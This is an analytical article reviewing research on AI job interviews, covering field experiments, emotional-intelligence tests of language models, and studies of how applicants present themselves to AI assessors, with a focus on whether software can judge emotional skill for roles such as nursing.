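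Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, reported figures from Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist. Nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's power to predict success in the job in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Common sense suggests it would help more in those jobs, but 4% is still small, and HireVue decided that the benefit did not outweigh the concern about bias.

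These are HireVue's own figures about a feature it was abandoning under public pressure. They describe what its software could extract from recorded answers, so they do not show that tone and expression matter little on a hospital ward. WIRED's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that HireVue was still using some nonverbal data, including intonation and behaviour. The EU has since banned emotion recognition in the workplace, with narrow exceptions.

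Newer models seem to get more from voice and video. *E-AVI* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores interviews from words, sound and images. On a public set of about 2,000 recorded answers, its ranking correlated with human ratings at 0.54. The correlation fell to 0.44 without the words, 0.46 without the sound and 0.49 without the images. But this system was predicting human ratings, while HireVue was predicting success at work. People who rate a video probably respond to the speaker's voice and face, so a model that imitates them will benefit from using both, even if neither shows how well the speaker would do the job.

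### What does a one-way interview leave out?

In a one-way interview, an applicant can describe how they would calm an angry relative, but they cannot show that they can do it, or that they notice when someone is upset, because nobody else is there. This objection is stronger than the one about faces, but it applies to the format whether software or a person scores the interview.

Humour is a small example. *Why AI job interviews are no laughing matter* (Gloor, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), an article for the business school IMD, reports that applicants who used humour with human interviewers raised their chances of selection by 7.9% and cut their odds of rejection by 19.8%. A joke works partly because the speaker can watch the listener and adjust, but an AI interviewer gives no such feedback. The article also argues that AI would struggle with the kind of joke two people might share about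 a university they both attended. Humour appears in only about 10% of professional communication, so a model has few examples to learn its value from.

The article uses a review of other research to predict how AI interviewers will react to jokes, and does not report testing any. Whether human interviewers react the right way is also debatable. Gloor and colleagues note that people tend to rate humorous men more favourably than humorous women. An interviewer who laughs may be recognising social skill, or may simply be responding to someone like themselves. Software that ignored the joke would miss the skill but also avoid the favouritism.

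A live AI interview restores some of the exchange. If an applicant says "I calmed him down", the software can ask what exactly they said and how the man reacted. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, which tested a chatbot that interviews people to assess personality, notes that short answers with little context can make the scores less accurate. Follow-up questions should help with that problem.

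However, a longer conversation does not necessarily help software predict how someone would behave. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a language model predicted how 46 people would answer 25 questions about dilemmas. It was right 39.2% of the time with no information about the person, 39.5% with their answers to a core set of interview questions, and 40.0% when it also had their answers to follow-up questions. Always choosing the most common answer was right 40.7% of the time. The sample was small and the dilemmas did not test emotional skill, but the result is a reason not to assume that follow-up questions reveal what a person would do.

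Most live AI interviews also ask applicants to talk about dealing with people, so applicants still don't have to handle anyone's feelings. An employer could have the software play an angry relative, as an actor does in a role play, and score the applicant's behaviour rather than a description of it. This would be good evidence only if applicants treated the simulated relative as they would a real one.

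### Can software judge emotional skill from words alone?

Defenders of AI interviewers can reply that the software can score what applicants say they did, as a human interviewer does in a structured behavioural interview. The evidence it needs is in the applicants' words, so it doesn't have to recognise their emotions.

Words carry much of the information that scoring models use. Zhang and colleagues compared models that predicted the trained raters' personality scores on a 1-to-5 scale. The best text-only model was typically off by about 0.35 points, and the best model that also used sound and video was hardly any better. This small error is less impressive than it sounds, because ratings usually cluster around the middle of a scale and a model can get close by always guessing the average.

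Simpler software does less well. Cronje (2025), in *Examining personality assessment in asynchronous video interviews (AVI)*, wrote a program that counted keywords in 161 people's interview answers. Its personality scores correlated with those of trained raters at 0.29, with closer agreement on some traits than others. The scores were related, but the program and the raters would often have ranked the same two applicants differently.

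General-purpose language models have given mixed results. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4, which had no training on the ratings, was typically off by about 0.8 points. But in *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025), two GPT models scored the tone and politeness of interview transcripts much as HR managers did. Politeness is easier to recognise in a transcript than, say, a sense of when a patient wants to be left alone. Newer models are much more capable, so the poor results are weak evidence of what software can do now.

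Wang and colleagues used workers in jobs closer to those in dispute for one of their tests. They scored interviews with 101 front-line employees of three hotels in southern China, and the system's rankings correlated with HR staff's ratings at 0.64. The final test included only about a tenth of the employees, so the true correlation could be considerably lower or somewhat higher. The study also didn't collect ratings from hotel guests.

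It is less clear whether machine scores of personality predict job performance. Campion found that they correlate with personality questionnaires, but that no study had yet shown that they predict performance. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* offers some evidence that adding chatbot scores predicts work-related outcomes better than questionnaires alone. Neither result directly concerns emotional skill. An agreeable person may still misread a patient, so even a good measure of agreeableness does not measure the ability to perceive and manage emotions.

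### What do emotional-intelligence tests show about language models?

Language models do very well on tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. Each question describes a situation and asks what someone is feeling or how best to handle it. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the correct answer is that Alfonso probably feels relief. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (2024), Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues had already found that language models could beat people on a situational judgement test.

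Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data, since three of the tests are available online. But the models also averaged 86% on a copyrighted test of managing one's own emotions, where people averaged 56%. The people were mostly students, university staff and online workers, so the comparison does not show that the models understand emotions better than experienced nurses do. Schlegel and colleagues ran the tests in December 2024 and January 2025, and today's models would probably do at least as well.

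Schlegel and colleagues then had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of the tests, with correct answers. In all, 467 people took an original test and its new version. The two were about equally difficult overall, and people's scores on them correlated at 0.46. The new questions were somewhat less varied, and scores on them may have correlated slightly less with scores on other emotional-intelligence tests. Even so, a language model can evidently write plausible questions about emotional situations and identify good answers, which is a large part of preparing an interview.

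These results further weaken the answer-key argument. The correct answers came from experts or psychological theory, so at least some emotional understanding can be tested with an answer key. An employer could give applicants such a test and mark it with a simple computer program, without AI. However, the key may not suit every workplace. Schlegel and colleagues note that researchers developed the tests in Australia and Switzerland, and that a response considered right in those countries may be wrong in another culture.

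But taking the test is a different task from judging an applicant. In the test, the description includes the relevant facts, and the model only has to choose the best answer. An interviewer hears one person's account of an event, which may leave out or improve the important parts, and has to estimate how that person will behave with someone else in the future. Knowing what a good response looks like helps the interviewer recognise one, but not determine whether the applicant would really respond that way or has only learned to describe it.

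The same is true of responding well to people's feelings. Schlegel and colleagues cite a study in which raters found ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions on an online forum more empathetic than doctors' answers. That is evidence that a language model can write a kind reply. But a doctor who is good with patients may not be good at choosing other doctors, and there is no reason to assume that responding well and judging others' responses go together in software.

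*InterviewPlayground* (2026) tests something closer to the ability an employer needs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, rated how much support and rapport the interviewer offered in excerpts from research interviews. Human raters agreed with each other moderately, and the model agreed with their typical rating about as well. So a language model can judge how one person treats another in a transcript roughly as consistently as people can. But most job interviews provide no such transcript, so the software has to rely on the applicant's own account of how they treat people. Applicants can also ask a language model to write that account, and then the software may be scoring what a model wrote instead of the applicant's understanding of emotions.

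## What have field experiments found about AI interviews and interpersonal ability?

Three field experiments have tested AI interviewers on real job applicants, each giving the software a different task. Jabarian and Henkel had it ask the questions, and Avery and colleagues had it score recorded answers. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) had it do both, then tested whether its reports helped recruiters choose candidates. Only Jabarian and Henkel studied a job that consists mainly of dealing with the public.

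### Does it matter who asks the questions?

*Voice AI and Job Interviews* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. From March to June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications for entry-level jobs, of which 67,056 were eligible. Of the eligible applicants, 40,103 were randomly assigned to an AI voice agent called Anna and 13,557 to a human recruiter. The other 13,396 could choose between the two. Jabarian and Henkel registered the trial the day before applications opened, which made it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

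A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Anna and the recruiters followed the same guide, which listed up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Anna told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants who completed the interview then took a test of English and analytical skill. In every group, a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer, so the experiment tested only whether software can gather the information a recruiter needs.

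| Share of all applicants who | AI interviewer | Human interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% | 12% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% | 18% |
| Were still employed a month after starting | 5.42% | 4.62% | 17% |

The August 2025 version of the paper reports that, for every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews produced about ten more offers and eight more employees who lasted a month. The researchers later followed the workers for longer, so accounts of the experiment differ on how long the retention advantage lasted. In Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*, from November 2026, Jabarian said it lasted up to four months and that the two groups of workers were equally productive. The July 2026 version by Jabarian and Henkel also reports higher retention with no decline in productivity.

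The 17% figure is based on everyone who applied, so it rises when more people are hired, even if each of them is just as likely to leave. Among people who started work, about 82% in both groups were still there a month later. The AI interviews led recruiters to make more offers, and a larger share of those who accepted started work (73%, against 69% after a human interview). Retention and productivity did not fall with the extra hires, so the recruiters probably had not just lowered their standards.

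Few recruiters at the firm had expected this. In a survey of 173 of them after the experiment, 48% predicted that AI interviews would lower retention, 13% predicted that they would raise it, and 61% thought the interviews would be worse. Much of the support for confining AI interviewers to testing knowledge comes from the opinions of people who work in hiring, and in this experiment those opinions did not predict the results well.

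Jabarian attributes the results to consistency. Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten of the 14 topics, compared with a quarter of recruiters' interviews. Recruiters more often ended an interview early because the applicant did not meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the workplace. The AI interviews also had more exchanges between interviewer and applicant. In recruiters' interviews, more exchanges were associated with job offers.

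Other explanations are possible. The AI interviews took place sooner, and applicants in this industry often apply to several recruitment firms at once, so some of the benefit may have come from reaching them first. Recruiters also assessed the AI interviews from recordings, whereas they had conducted the human interviews themselves. They gave the AI interviews slightly higher marks, averaging 2.01 out of 3 against 1.90, entirely because they gave fewer applicants the lowest mark. Recruiters may be more lenient with a recording than with an applicant on whom they have just spent ten minutes in a poor interview.

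The software had technical problems in 7% of interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to go on talking to an AI. In a follow-up survey, applicants found the AI interviews less natural than the human ones but rated the recruiting firm about the same. Gender discrimination was reported by 3.3% of respondents interviewed by the AI and 6.0% of those interviewed by a human. Only 14% of those invited answered the survey, and the 6.0% represents about 20 people, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the experiment ended.

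### Did the customer-service experiment test emotional skill?

Customer service is an emotional-skill role by most definitions. PSG did not end up with worse staff by the measures the company had, so the experiment is evidence against the claim that AI interviewers are unsuitable for all such roles.

The experiment provides much less evidence about whether software can assess emotional skill, because the recruiters hardly assessed it either. They considered applicants' customer service experience, their spoken English, the risk that they would soon leave, and whether their salary expectations matched the pay. The interview guide covered topics such as commuting, working hours, career goals and education. An applicant who was good at calming angry callers would have had little chance to show it to Anna or to a recruiter.

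Retention might be an indirect sign of emotional skill, because call-centre work is stressful and someone who can't manage their feelings may not last. But the main reasons workers gave for leaving were another job, a return to education, and family or childcare duties. The employer dismissed workers mostly for absences or failed performance checks. The split between resignations and dismissals was almost the same in both groups. Equal productivity is reassuring, but a call centre can measure productivity by how quickly staff handle calls as well as by how callers feel afterwards.

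Jabarian and Henkel used interview transcripts to count how often applicants asked questions or gave brief signals of attention or agreement, such as "I see". In interviews with recruiters, applicants who did either more often were less likely to get an offer, perhaps because they had less to say about themselves. But listening and asking questions are part of handling a customer well. Applicants did both less often with Anna, the AI interviewer, which may have improved their chances of an offer without making them any better at the job.

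Recruiters also gave less weight to the interview, and somewhat more to the English test, when Anna had conducted the interview. Among applicants who came in person, a rise of one standard deviation in the interview score increased the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points after a human interview and 7 after an AI interview. An employer that wanted to hire for warmth would need to watch for this, because if warmth shows only in the conversation and recruiters discount conversations they did not take part in, warmth will have less influence on who gets the job, even if the software brings it out well.

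### Does software score soft skills better than recruiters?

In 2024 Avery and colleagues advertised for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They compared the software's scores with recruiters' scores for 1,019 applicants who completed a one-way interview. Each applicant had up to two minutes to answer each of five questions about past behaviour.

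A widely used commercial tool scored the transcripts. It was trained on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. Four professional recruiters watched or listened to the same answers and scored them on the same criteria. They therefore had information from the applicants' faces or voices that the tool lacked.

Nearly all the qualities scored would count as soft skills. All applicants were assessed on communication, drive, adaptability, dependability and composure. Programmers and web designers also answered a question about problem-solving, while content creators answered one about building relationships. Composure and relationship-building are closest to emotional skill, but the only evidence for them was applicants' own accounts of a time they felt overwhelmed or of a good relationship they had built.

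The software's scores often differed from the recruiters'. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.43, while the four recruiters' scores for a sample of 100 applicants correlated with one another at 0.66. An employer relying on the software would have shortlisted different people. Men made up 59% of the applicants, but 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the software's. Black, Hispanic and other applicants from groups underrepresented in technology made up 32% of the pool, 30% of the recruiters' top quarter and 37% of the software's.

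Only the top quarters can be compared fairly, because the recruiters gave so many applicants the same high score that their top tenth and top quarter contained the same people. Comparing the top tenths, where only 42% of the software's choices were men, makes the gaps look even larger. We can't tell from the shortlists alone whether the software or the recruiters were more accurate, because that depends on which applicants were actually better.

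The researchers looked for the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later and found roughly 80% of them. The table shows how much an applicant's chance of each outcome rose, in percentage points, when their interview score was one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome a year later | Software's score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| In work, if unemployed when they applied | 7.9 | 1.2 |
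| Senior position | 6.1 | –1.2 |

About 44% of applicants with average scores had a new job or role. The share was about 51% among applicants whom the software scored one standard deviation higher, and 48% among those whom the recruiters scored one standard deviation higher. When the researchers analyzed both scores together, the software's score still predicted new jobs, and the recruiters' score added almost nothing to the prediction.

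These effects are small. The software's score accounted for about 2% of the differences in who found a new job, a correlation of about 0.14. The software's lead over the recruiters is also less certain than it looks in the table. It is statistically clear only for seniority, which the researchers had not registered as an outcome in advance. Seniority is also the weakest test of the three, because someone with a senior title a year later may already have had one when they applied, and may have talked about it in the interview.

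Recruiters seem to have formed an impression early and carried it through the interview. Their marks for the first answer correlated with their marks for later ones at more than 0.80, compared with about 0.5 for the software. Their scores also changed over the working day and predicted new jobs less well later on.

Some of the software's advantage may come from having learned from many experts, while most applicants had only one recruiter. Averaging several recruiters' judgments would cancel out some of their individual errors. If those errors were independent, averaging all four recruiters would, by the standard formula, raise their figure for new jobs from 3.9 points to about 4.5. This would still be well below the software's 7.2 and would take four times as much recruiter time.

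Avery and colleagues conclude that the software detects soft skills and potential that recruiters overlook. The results fit that explanation but also fit others. Most of the applicants would have had to impress another interviewer to get a new job, so the software may have been good at finding people who interview well. Its score may also reflect experience, since applicants with more impressive careers have better stories to tell. And the researchers compared career outcomes with the overall score, not with the marks for composure or relationship-building, so the software could have judged those two qualities badly and still predicted outcomes well.

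Even so, the result weakens the argument that people should assess soft skills because they judge them better. The experienced professionals used a structured scale and could hear applicants' tone of voice and often see their faces, but they did no better than a program that read the words, and probably did worse.

### Do AI interview reports help recruiters choose?

Aka and colleagues used micro1's live AI interviewer in their experiments. The experiments were about technical jobs, so they are better evidence for the part of the claim about knowledge.

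In the first experiment, 4,323 people applied for four kinds of engineering job, and 1,108 completed the AI interview. Recruiters then drew up shortlists from two randomly formed groups of these applicants. For one group they saw CVs with an automated CV score, and for the other they also saw the AI interview report. A hiring manager conducted the final interview without knowing which group the applicant came from. The pass rate was 46% when recruiters had seen the reports and 29% when they had not. The estimated difference was 17.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5.

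A standard error measures how far chance could have shifted an estimate. The true difference probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, or between 1 and 34 points. The range is wide because only 140 people reached the final interview. The reports probably helped, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they helped a little or a lot.

The second experiment tested the interview as part of an ordinary hiring process for a junior web-development job. Of 34,493 applicants, 25,536 were invited to an AI interview and the rest went through conventional screening. Recruiters picked 35 finalists from each group. The hiring manager passed 19 finalists from the AI group and 12 from the conventional group, a difference of 20.0 percentage points with a standard error of 11.8. This result is compatible with a very large benefit or with none. Recruiters also had nearly three times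 as many applicants to choose from in the AI group, which the researchers estimate could account for up to 4.5 points of the difference.

Much of the benefit seems to come from catching applicants who exaggerate their skills. About 21% of those who completed the AI interview in the second experiment listed at least one required technology on their CV but could not show any knowledge of it. An independent software developer read 60 of the transcripts and agreed with the AI on 96% of judgements about whether the applicant had shown any skill, and was harsher in the seven cases where they differed. Judging whether someone knows a programming language at all is much easier than telling a good programmer from a very good one, but it is useful when about a fifth of these applicants exaggerate on their CVs.

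The reports were most useful for junior jobs. Aka and colleagues trained models on the platform's past records to predict who would pass the final interview. They measured accuracy by the chance that a model would rank a randomly chosen applicant who passed above one who failed, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding the AI ratings raised this from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior jobs, and from 0.78 to 0.86 for others. Junior applicants have short CVs, so an interview can add more. The records include only applicants recruiters had already sent forward, and some hiring managers may have heard about the AI's findings.

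Emotional skill played little part in any of this. To pass the software's screening in the second experiment, applicants needed "at least Mid-level soft skills", but they also had to meet standards in three technologies, experience and conduct during the test, so the result can't show whether the soft-skill rating helped. Passing the final interview is also only a predictor of how someone will do the job. Zhao and Wei warn that success at a recruitment task doesn't prove that a system selects the right employees. Aka and colleagues had no data on performance after hiring, describe their estimates as the upper end of what an AI interview can achieve, and regard nontechnical jobs as an open question.

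### Who drops out, and who chooses the AI?

An interview can also change who stays in the applicant pool. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned applicants to different next steps. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Of those invited to a live video interview with a person, 68% took part, and of those invited to a one-way interview, 40% completed it. By using one-way interviews, the employer therefore lost 53% of the applicants who would otherwise have continued. The live group had just 94 people, so the 68% could easily be off by several points, but the gap between the two kinds of interview is too large to be due to chance.

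Many of the people who gave up had strong CVs. Among applicants with CV scores in the top quarter, 89% confirmed their interest, 70% attended a live interview and 40% completed a one-way interview. Women were about five percentage points less likely than men to complete a one-way interview, although they were just as likely to click the link.

The interview format deterred applicants more than the use of AI did. Applicants learned in advance whether AI or a person would assess their recording. Completion was about 3 percentage points lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance, and 6 points lower for video than for audio alone. In a separate survey experiment, 606 people with relevant skills imagined being invited to either a one-way recorded interview or a live one. The one-way group thought the employer had invited a larger share of applicants (35%, against 21% for the live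 group) and rated the process as less fair. Both beliefs were associated with less willingness to take part. An employer that asks for recordings could therefore lose many of the same applicants even if a person watches every one.

Aka and colleagues found an even higher drop-out rate with a live AI interview, which 75% of invited applicants did not complete. The study had no human interview of the same length for comparison, so it is unclear how many dropped out because of the AI and how many because the interview took 30 to 40 minutes. CV scores, education, experience and sex together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Motivation may explain more, since five months later 21% of those who had completed the interview and failed it reported a new job, compared with 16% of those who never completed it. Aka and colleagues also estimate that applicants spent about 53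 hours on interviews for each hour recruiters saved.

In the customer-service experiment, most applicants seemed happy to talk to Anna, the AI interviewer. Among those who were offered a choice and made one, 78% picked Anna over a recruiter, including 82% of people applying remotely and 69% of those who came in person. Convenience is a likely reason, since Anna was available at any time, including straight after the invitation. This does not contradict the drop-out from one-way interviews, because Anna replied to people, the call was short, and applicants knew that a person would make the decision.

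Applicants who chose Anna scored lower on the later tests, averaging 3.14 out of 6 for English compared with 3.37 for those who chose a recruiter. An employer could therefore learn something about applicants from their choice. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes how Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi used data from the experiment to model the consequences. If the employer ignores the choice, it hires more people, including more who are unsuitable. If it secretly takes the choice into account, its hiring improves, but weaker applicants do worse than if their interviewer had been assigned at random. They still do worse when everyone knows that the choice counts. In the model's simulations, combining human and AI screening gave the best overall results.

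None of the three experiments measured whether emotionally skilled applicants are more likely to drop out or to ask for a human interviewer. If they were, hospitals and schools would have a serious problem. Someone who is good with people may well prefer a human interviewer, and if the only option is a recording, they may withdraw before anyone has judged their empathy.

### What would test emotional skill directly?

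Sales work offers a closer test than programming, because a salesperson must read and respond to a customer. Aka and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chakraborty, Chiong, Dover and Sudhir, who used recordings of two-sided video interviews to develop models that detect persuasion skills in applicants for sales jobs. Some of the models combined AI with human judgement. In a two-sided conversation the applicant has someone to persuade, so the software can assess persuasion directly. Persuasion is only one part of emotional skill, though, and a good salesperson may not be good at comforting a patient.

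A hospital could run a more direct test by having software and a trained panel separately interview the same applicants for nursing jobs. It would hide both sets of scores from hiring managers so that the scores could not affect who got the job or how managers later treated the new nurses. After six months, it would ask patients and colleagues how well each nurse listened, explained things and handled distress, then check which scores better predicted their answers. Both interviewers would need to ask the same questions, or the hospital would not know whether a difference came from the interviewer or the questions.

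The main obstacle is the number of nurses needed. If the panel's scores had a validity of 0.3 and the software's 0.2, and the two agreed about as well as software and recruiters did in the technology experiment, it would take roughly 900 hires to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few hospitals recruit that many nurses in a year, so several would have to run the same interviews and pool their results.

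## Do applicants show a machine the emotional skill they would show a person?

If hospitals ran this trial, the software might choose worse nurses than the panel even if it scored every answer perfectly. Applicants who expect a machine to ignore warmth may not show any, and no scorer can give credit for warmth an applicant didn't show.

In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) reported 12 studies with 13,342 participants. They found that people who expect AI to assess them emphasise their analytical side and play down their intuition.

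### How do people present themselves to AI?

In a pilot study, Goergen and colleagues advertised two identical event-planning jobs on the freelancing site Upwork. They told one group of applicants that an AI would assess them and the other that a person would. To convince the assessor, applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The 278 applicants averaged 4.41 for the AI and 4.02 for the person. This gap of 0.25 standard deviations (d = 0.25) means that the average applicant to the AI claimed to be more analytical than about 60% of those who expected a person. The true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice that size, and the researchers could not guarantee that the adverts were shown to freelancers at random.

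Study 1 was better controlled. The researchers asked 513 people to imagine applying to a fictitious college and told each of them, at random, that either an AI or a person would judge how they approached an unspecified task. On seven-point scales, people who expected the AI reported a more analytical approach (6.00 against 5.59, d = 0.44) and a less intuitive one (4.20 against 4.82, d = –0.43).

Participants also rated how much they expected their assessor to value analytical qualities over intuitive ones. They rated the AI 5.79 and the person 4.19, a much larger gap than the one in how they described themselves. Statistically, this belief accounted for about three-quarters of the rise in analytical answers and just over half of the fall in intuitive ones. These estimates are based on correlations, so the researchers later tried changing the belief itself.

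The 1,789 people in Study 4 had something at stake because they wanted to join a real research pool. They ranked eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical qualities add up to 10 if they all come first, 26 if they all come last, and 18 if neither kind is favoured. The median total was 18 for people who expected a person to assess them and 16 for those who expected an algorithm. This difference is small, equivalent to moving one analytical quality up two places.

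Three more experiments, each with more than 2,300 people, added something to the AI version of this task. The table gives the median totals, and a lower total means people described themselves as more analytical.

| What the researchers added | Person assesses | AI assesses | AI assesses, with the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants wrote down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong | 20 | 18 | 20 |
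| Participants read that it was a mistake to think an algorithm could not process emotion and intuition, and wrote down why | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Participants learned that a person would make the final decision | 20 | 18 | 19 |

The shift disappeared when people questioned their belief about AI. When they read that the belief was wrong, they presented themselves as slightly more intuitive than they would to a person. This is good evidence that the belief causes at least part of the shift.

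People also adjust how they present themselves to human assessors, so Study 3 included a group who described themselves with no mention of assessment. Their average analytical rating was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected AI. The difference from the unassessed group was more than twice as large for people who expected AI as for those who expected a human.

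In the same study, participants described themselves again at least four days later, and some had a different assessor the second time. If an employer had set a pass mark of 6, 27% of the participants would have passed only when AI assessed them. Some of that 27% is probably due to chance, because people rarely answer the same questions identically twice.

### Does this hide emotional skill?

Goergen and colleagues measured whether people presented themselves as analytical or intuitive, which is different from emotional skill. A nurse who works out that a patient is angry because he is frightened is using emotional skill, but she might well call it analysis. Most of the studies asked people to describe themselves, so they show what applicants would claim and not how they would treat anyone. In the ranking task, people could move an analytical quality up only by moving something else down.

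A result from Study 3 is more relevant to emotional skill. People who expected AI to assess them also gave less weight to ethical and social considerations when describing how they approach tasks. But they rated themselves lower on creativity, risk-taking and effort too, and all of these measures were exploratory.

Applicants in the customer-service experiment asked fewer questions and gave fewer signs of listening, which is some evidence about behaviour. But they knew that a recruiter would judge the interview, so the drop may have had less to do with what they thought AI would reward than with having nobody to listen to. If so, correcting applicants' beliefs about scoring would not restore this behaviour.

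If an AI interviewer makes all applicants seem less warm by the same amount, an employer that hires the top fifth will still choose the same people. An employer with a fixed pass mark will reject more applicants unless it lowers the mark. The ranking changes only if the effect is larger for some applicants than for others.

Study 2 looked for such differences among 1,166 American adults. The shift was about the same whatever people knew or felt about AI, and was clearly weaker only among older people. Very agreeable people may also have changed less, though this result could be due to chance. If so, it would help an employer looking for kindness, because the kindest applicants would describe themselves to a machine much as they do to a person, while others would play down their softer side.

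The kind of job may also matter. In Study 4, the shift did not depend on how much intuition people thought the position required, but the position was only a place in a research pool. Someone applying to be a nurse has a much clearer reason to talk about compassion, whether a person or a machine is assessing them.

### What do applicants do on camera?

In the first experiment in *From Opacity to Transparency*, by Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues, 466 people recorded a one-way interview for an imaginary management job that included resolving complaints from customers and employees. One group expected a person to evaluate the video, and another expected AI to do it. A third group expected AI and also read an explanation of what it would assess and how.

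Afterwards, the participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I told fictional stories to best present my credentials". On a seven-point scale, the group that expected AI and read no explanation scored 0.45 points higher for this kind of invention than the group that expected a person. They also scored 0.45 points lower for honestly promoting their abilities, and their stress rose more during the interview. The group that read the explanation did not differ from the group that expected a person.

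The researchers repeated the test with 398 people applying for a real writing job that paid $50 for two hours' work. Invention was again higher with unexplained AI, by 0.42 points, but it was still uncommon, averaging 1.5 out of 7 across all groups. People may not admit to making things up, so independent evaluators also compared each interview with a sample of the applicant's writing. They suspected the most exaggeration in the unexplained AI group.

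In the first experiment, the video platform also gave each applicant an "affinity" score out of 100, which its provider describes as a measure of politeness, trustworthiness, compassion and cooperation. Lakhiwal and colleagues found that the score was highest in the group that expected unexplained AI, at 61.4, compared with 56.8 in each of the other two groups. If applicants hide their warmth from AI, that group should have scored lowest.

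These applicants were probably not kinder than the rest, though an employer relying on the affinity score would have rated this group, the most stressed, as the most compassionate. The platform calculated the score from facial expressions, which are poor evidence of what people feel, let alone how they treat others. In a separate analysis of the videos, this group showed more mixing of happy and sad expressions, and the emotional tone of their words varied more. The researchers suggest that these applicants were covering their discomfort with positive signals, which would be surface acting.

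Human evaluators generally marked down applicants who exaggerated, according to *Interviewing with AI?*, an account of the research from Lakhiwal's university, the University of Georgia. The AI tool scored those applicants as highly as people who honestly described the same qualifications. This supports having a person judge what applicants say about themselves, although the study tested one commercial product and newer language models might be more likely to detect exaggeration.

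The two sets of studies give stronger evidence that people change their behaviour for AI than that they hide emotional skill from it. Applicants seem to guess what will score well and adjust to it, which may mean sounding logical for some and smiling at the camera for others. Both make an interview a worse guide to how someone will treat a patient.

### Do emotionally skilled applicants stay away?

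An applicant who refuses an AI interview can't show emotional skill in it. In *Choose what suits you*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 760 people to see who would accept one. On average, participants expected an AI interview to be fairer than an interview with a person, but also more likely to overlook what was unique about them. Expectations of fairness were higher among people whose main strengths were cognitive. People whose strengths were non-cognitive more strongly expected AI to overlook their individual qualities, and these expectations influenced how they looked for jobs.

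Non-cognitive strengths cover more than emotional skill, but the result suggests that people with good social abilities have more reason to avoid AI interviews. In an older study with consistent findings, *Dear Computer on My Desk, Which Candidate Fits Best?*, Schick and Fischer (2021) asked 96 German students to imagine that AI had rejected them for their dream job. The students doubted the quality of the assessment more when the AI had judged their personality or predicted their performance than when it had judged their skills, though the difference was small. They answered in early 2020, when few people had experienced an AI interview.

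Recent surveys give very different estimates of how many people refuse AI interviews. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software that includes a voice AI product, surveyed 1,200 US job seekers for *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026). Of these, 38% said they had withdrawn from a hiring process because it included an AI interview, and another 12% said they would. The most common reason, named by 33%, was a recorded video that AI scored with no person present. Fewer, 26%, objected to a required interview led by AI.

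A later Greenhouse survey asked 2,832 job seekers in five countries what they would do if an employer did not initially offer a conversation with a person (Human Resources Director, *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation*, 2026). Ten percent said they would withdraw, 27% would choose an AI interview, and 36% would prefer to apply only in writing.

Careerminds UK, a career-services company, got a similar result from 1,000 full-time workers in Britain. The Global Recruiter's *AI Job Interviews Prove Unpopular* (2026) reports that 11.2% would definitely or probably withdraw if the first interview was with AI, while 30.9% would continue without hesitation. Another 33.4% would continue but feel uncomfortable, and for 24.5% the decision would depend on the role or salary.

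The 38% is much higher than the other two figures largely because the question was different. Someone who has applied for 50 jobs and abandoned one AI interview belongs in the 38%, but might still accept the next invitation. Behaviour also depends on the format, since far more applicants abandoned the one-way interviews for technology jobs than refused to talk to the AI in the customer-service experiment. Some of the reluctance may be about screens more than AI. In a YouGov poll reported in TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI*, 70% of Britons said they would prefer a face-to-face interview to a video call.

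These percentages are for job seekers or workers in general, so they don't show whether nurses and teachers refuse more often than programmers. The 24.5% who would decide according to the role or salary could greatly raise or lower the refusal rate in a given profession. A nurse with several job offers can easily refuse, but one who works shifts may welcome an interview at midnight.

If applicants with exceptional emotional skill refused AI interviews more often than others, their share of the pool might fall only slightly. Suppose 500 people apply for nursing jobs and 100 of them have exceptional emotional skill. At the rate in the Careerminds survey, about 56 of the 500 would withdraw. If 20% of the exceptional applicants and 9% of the others withdrew, 80 exceptional applicants would remain in a pool of 444, and their share would fall from 20% to 18%.

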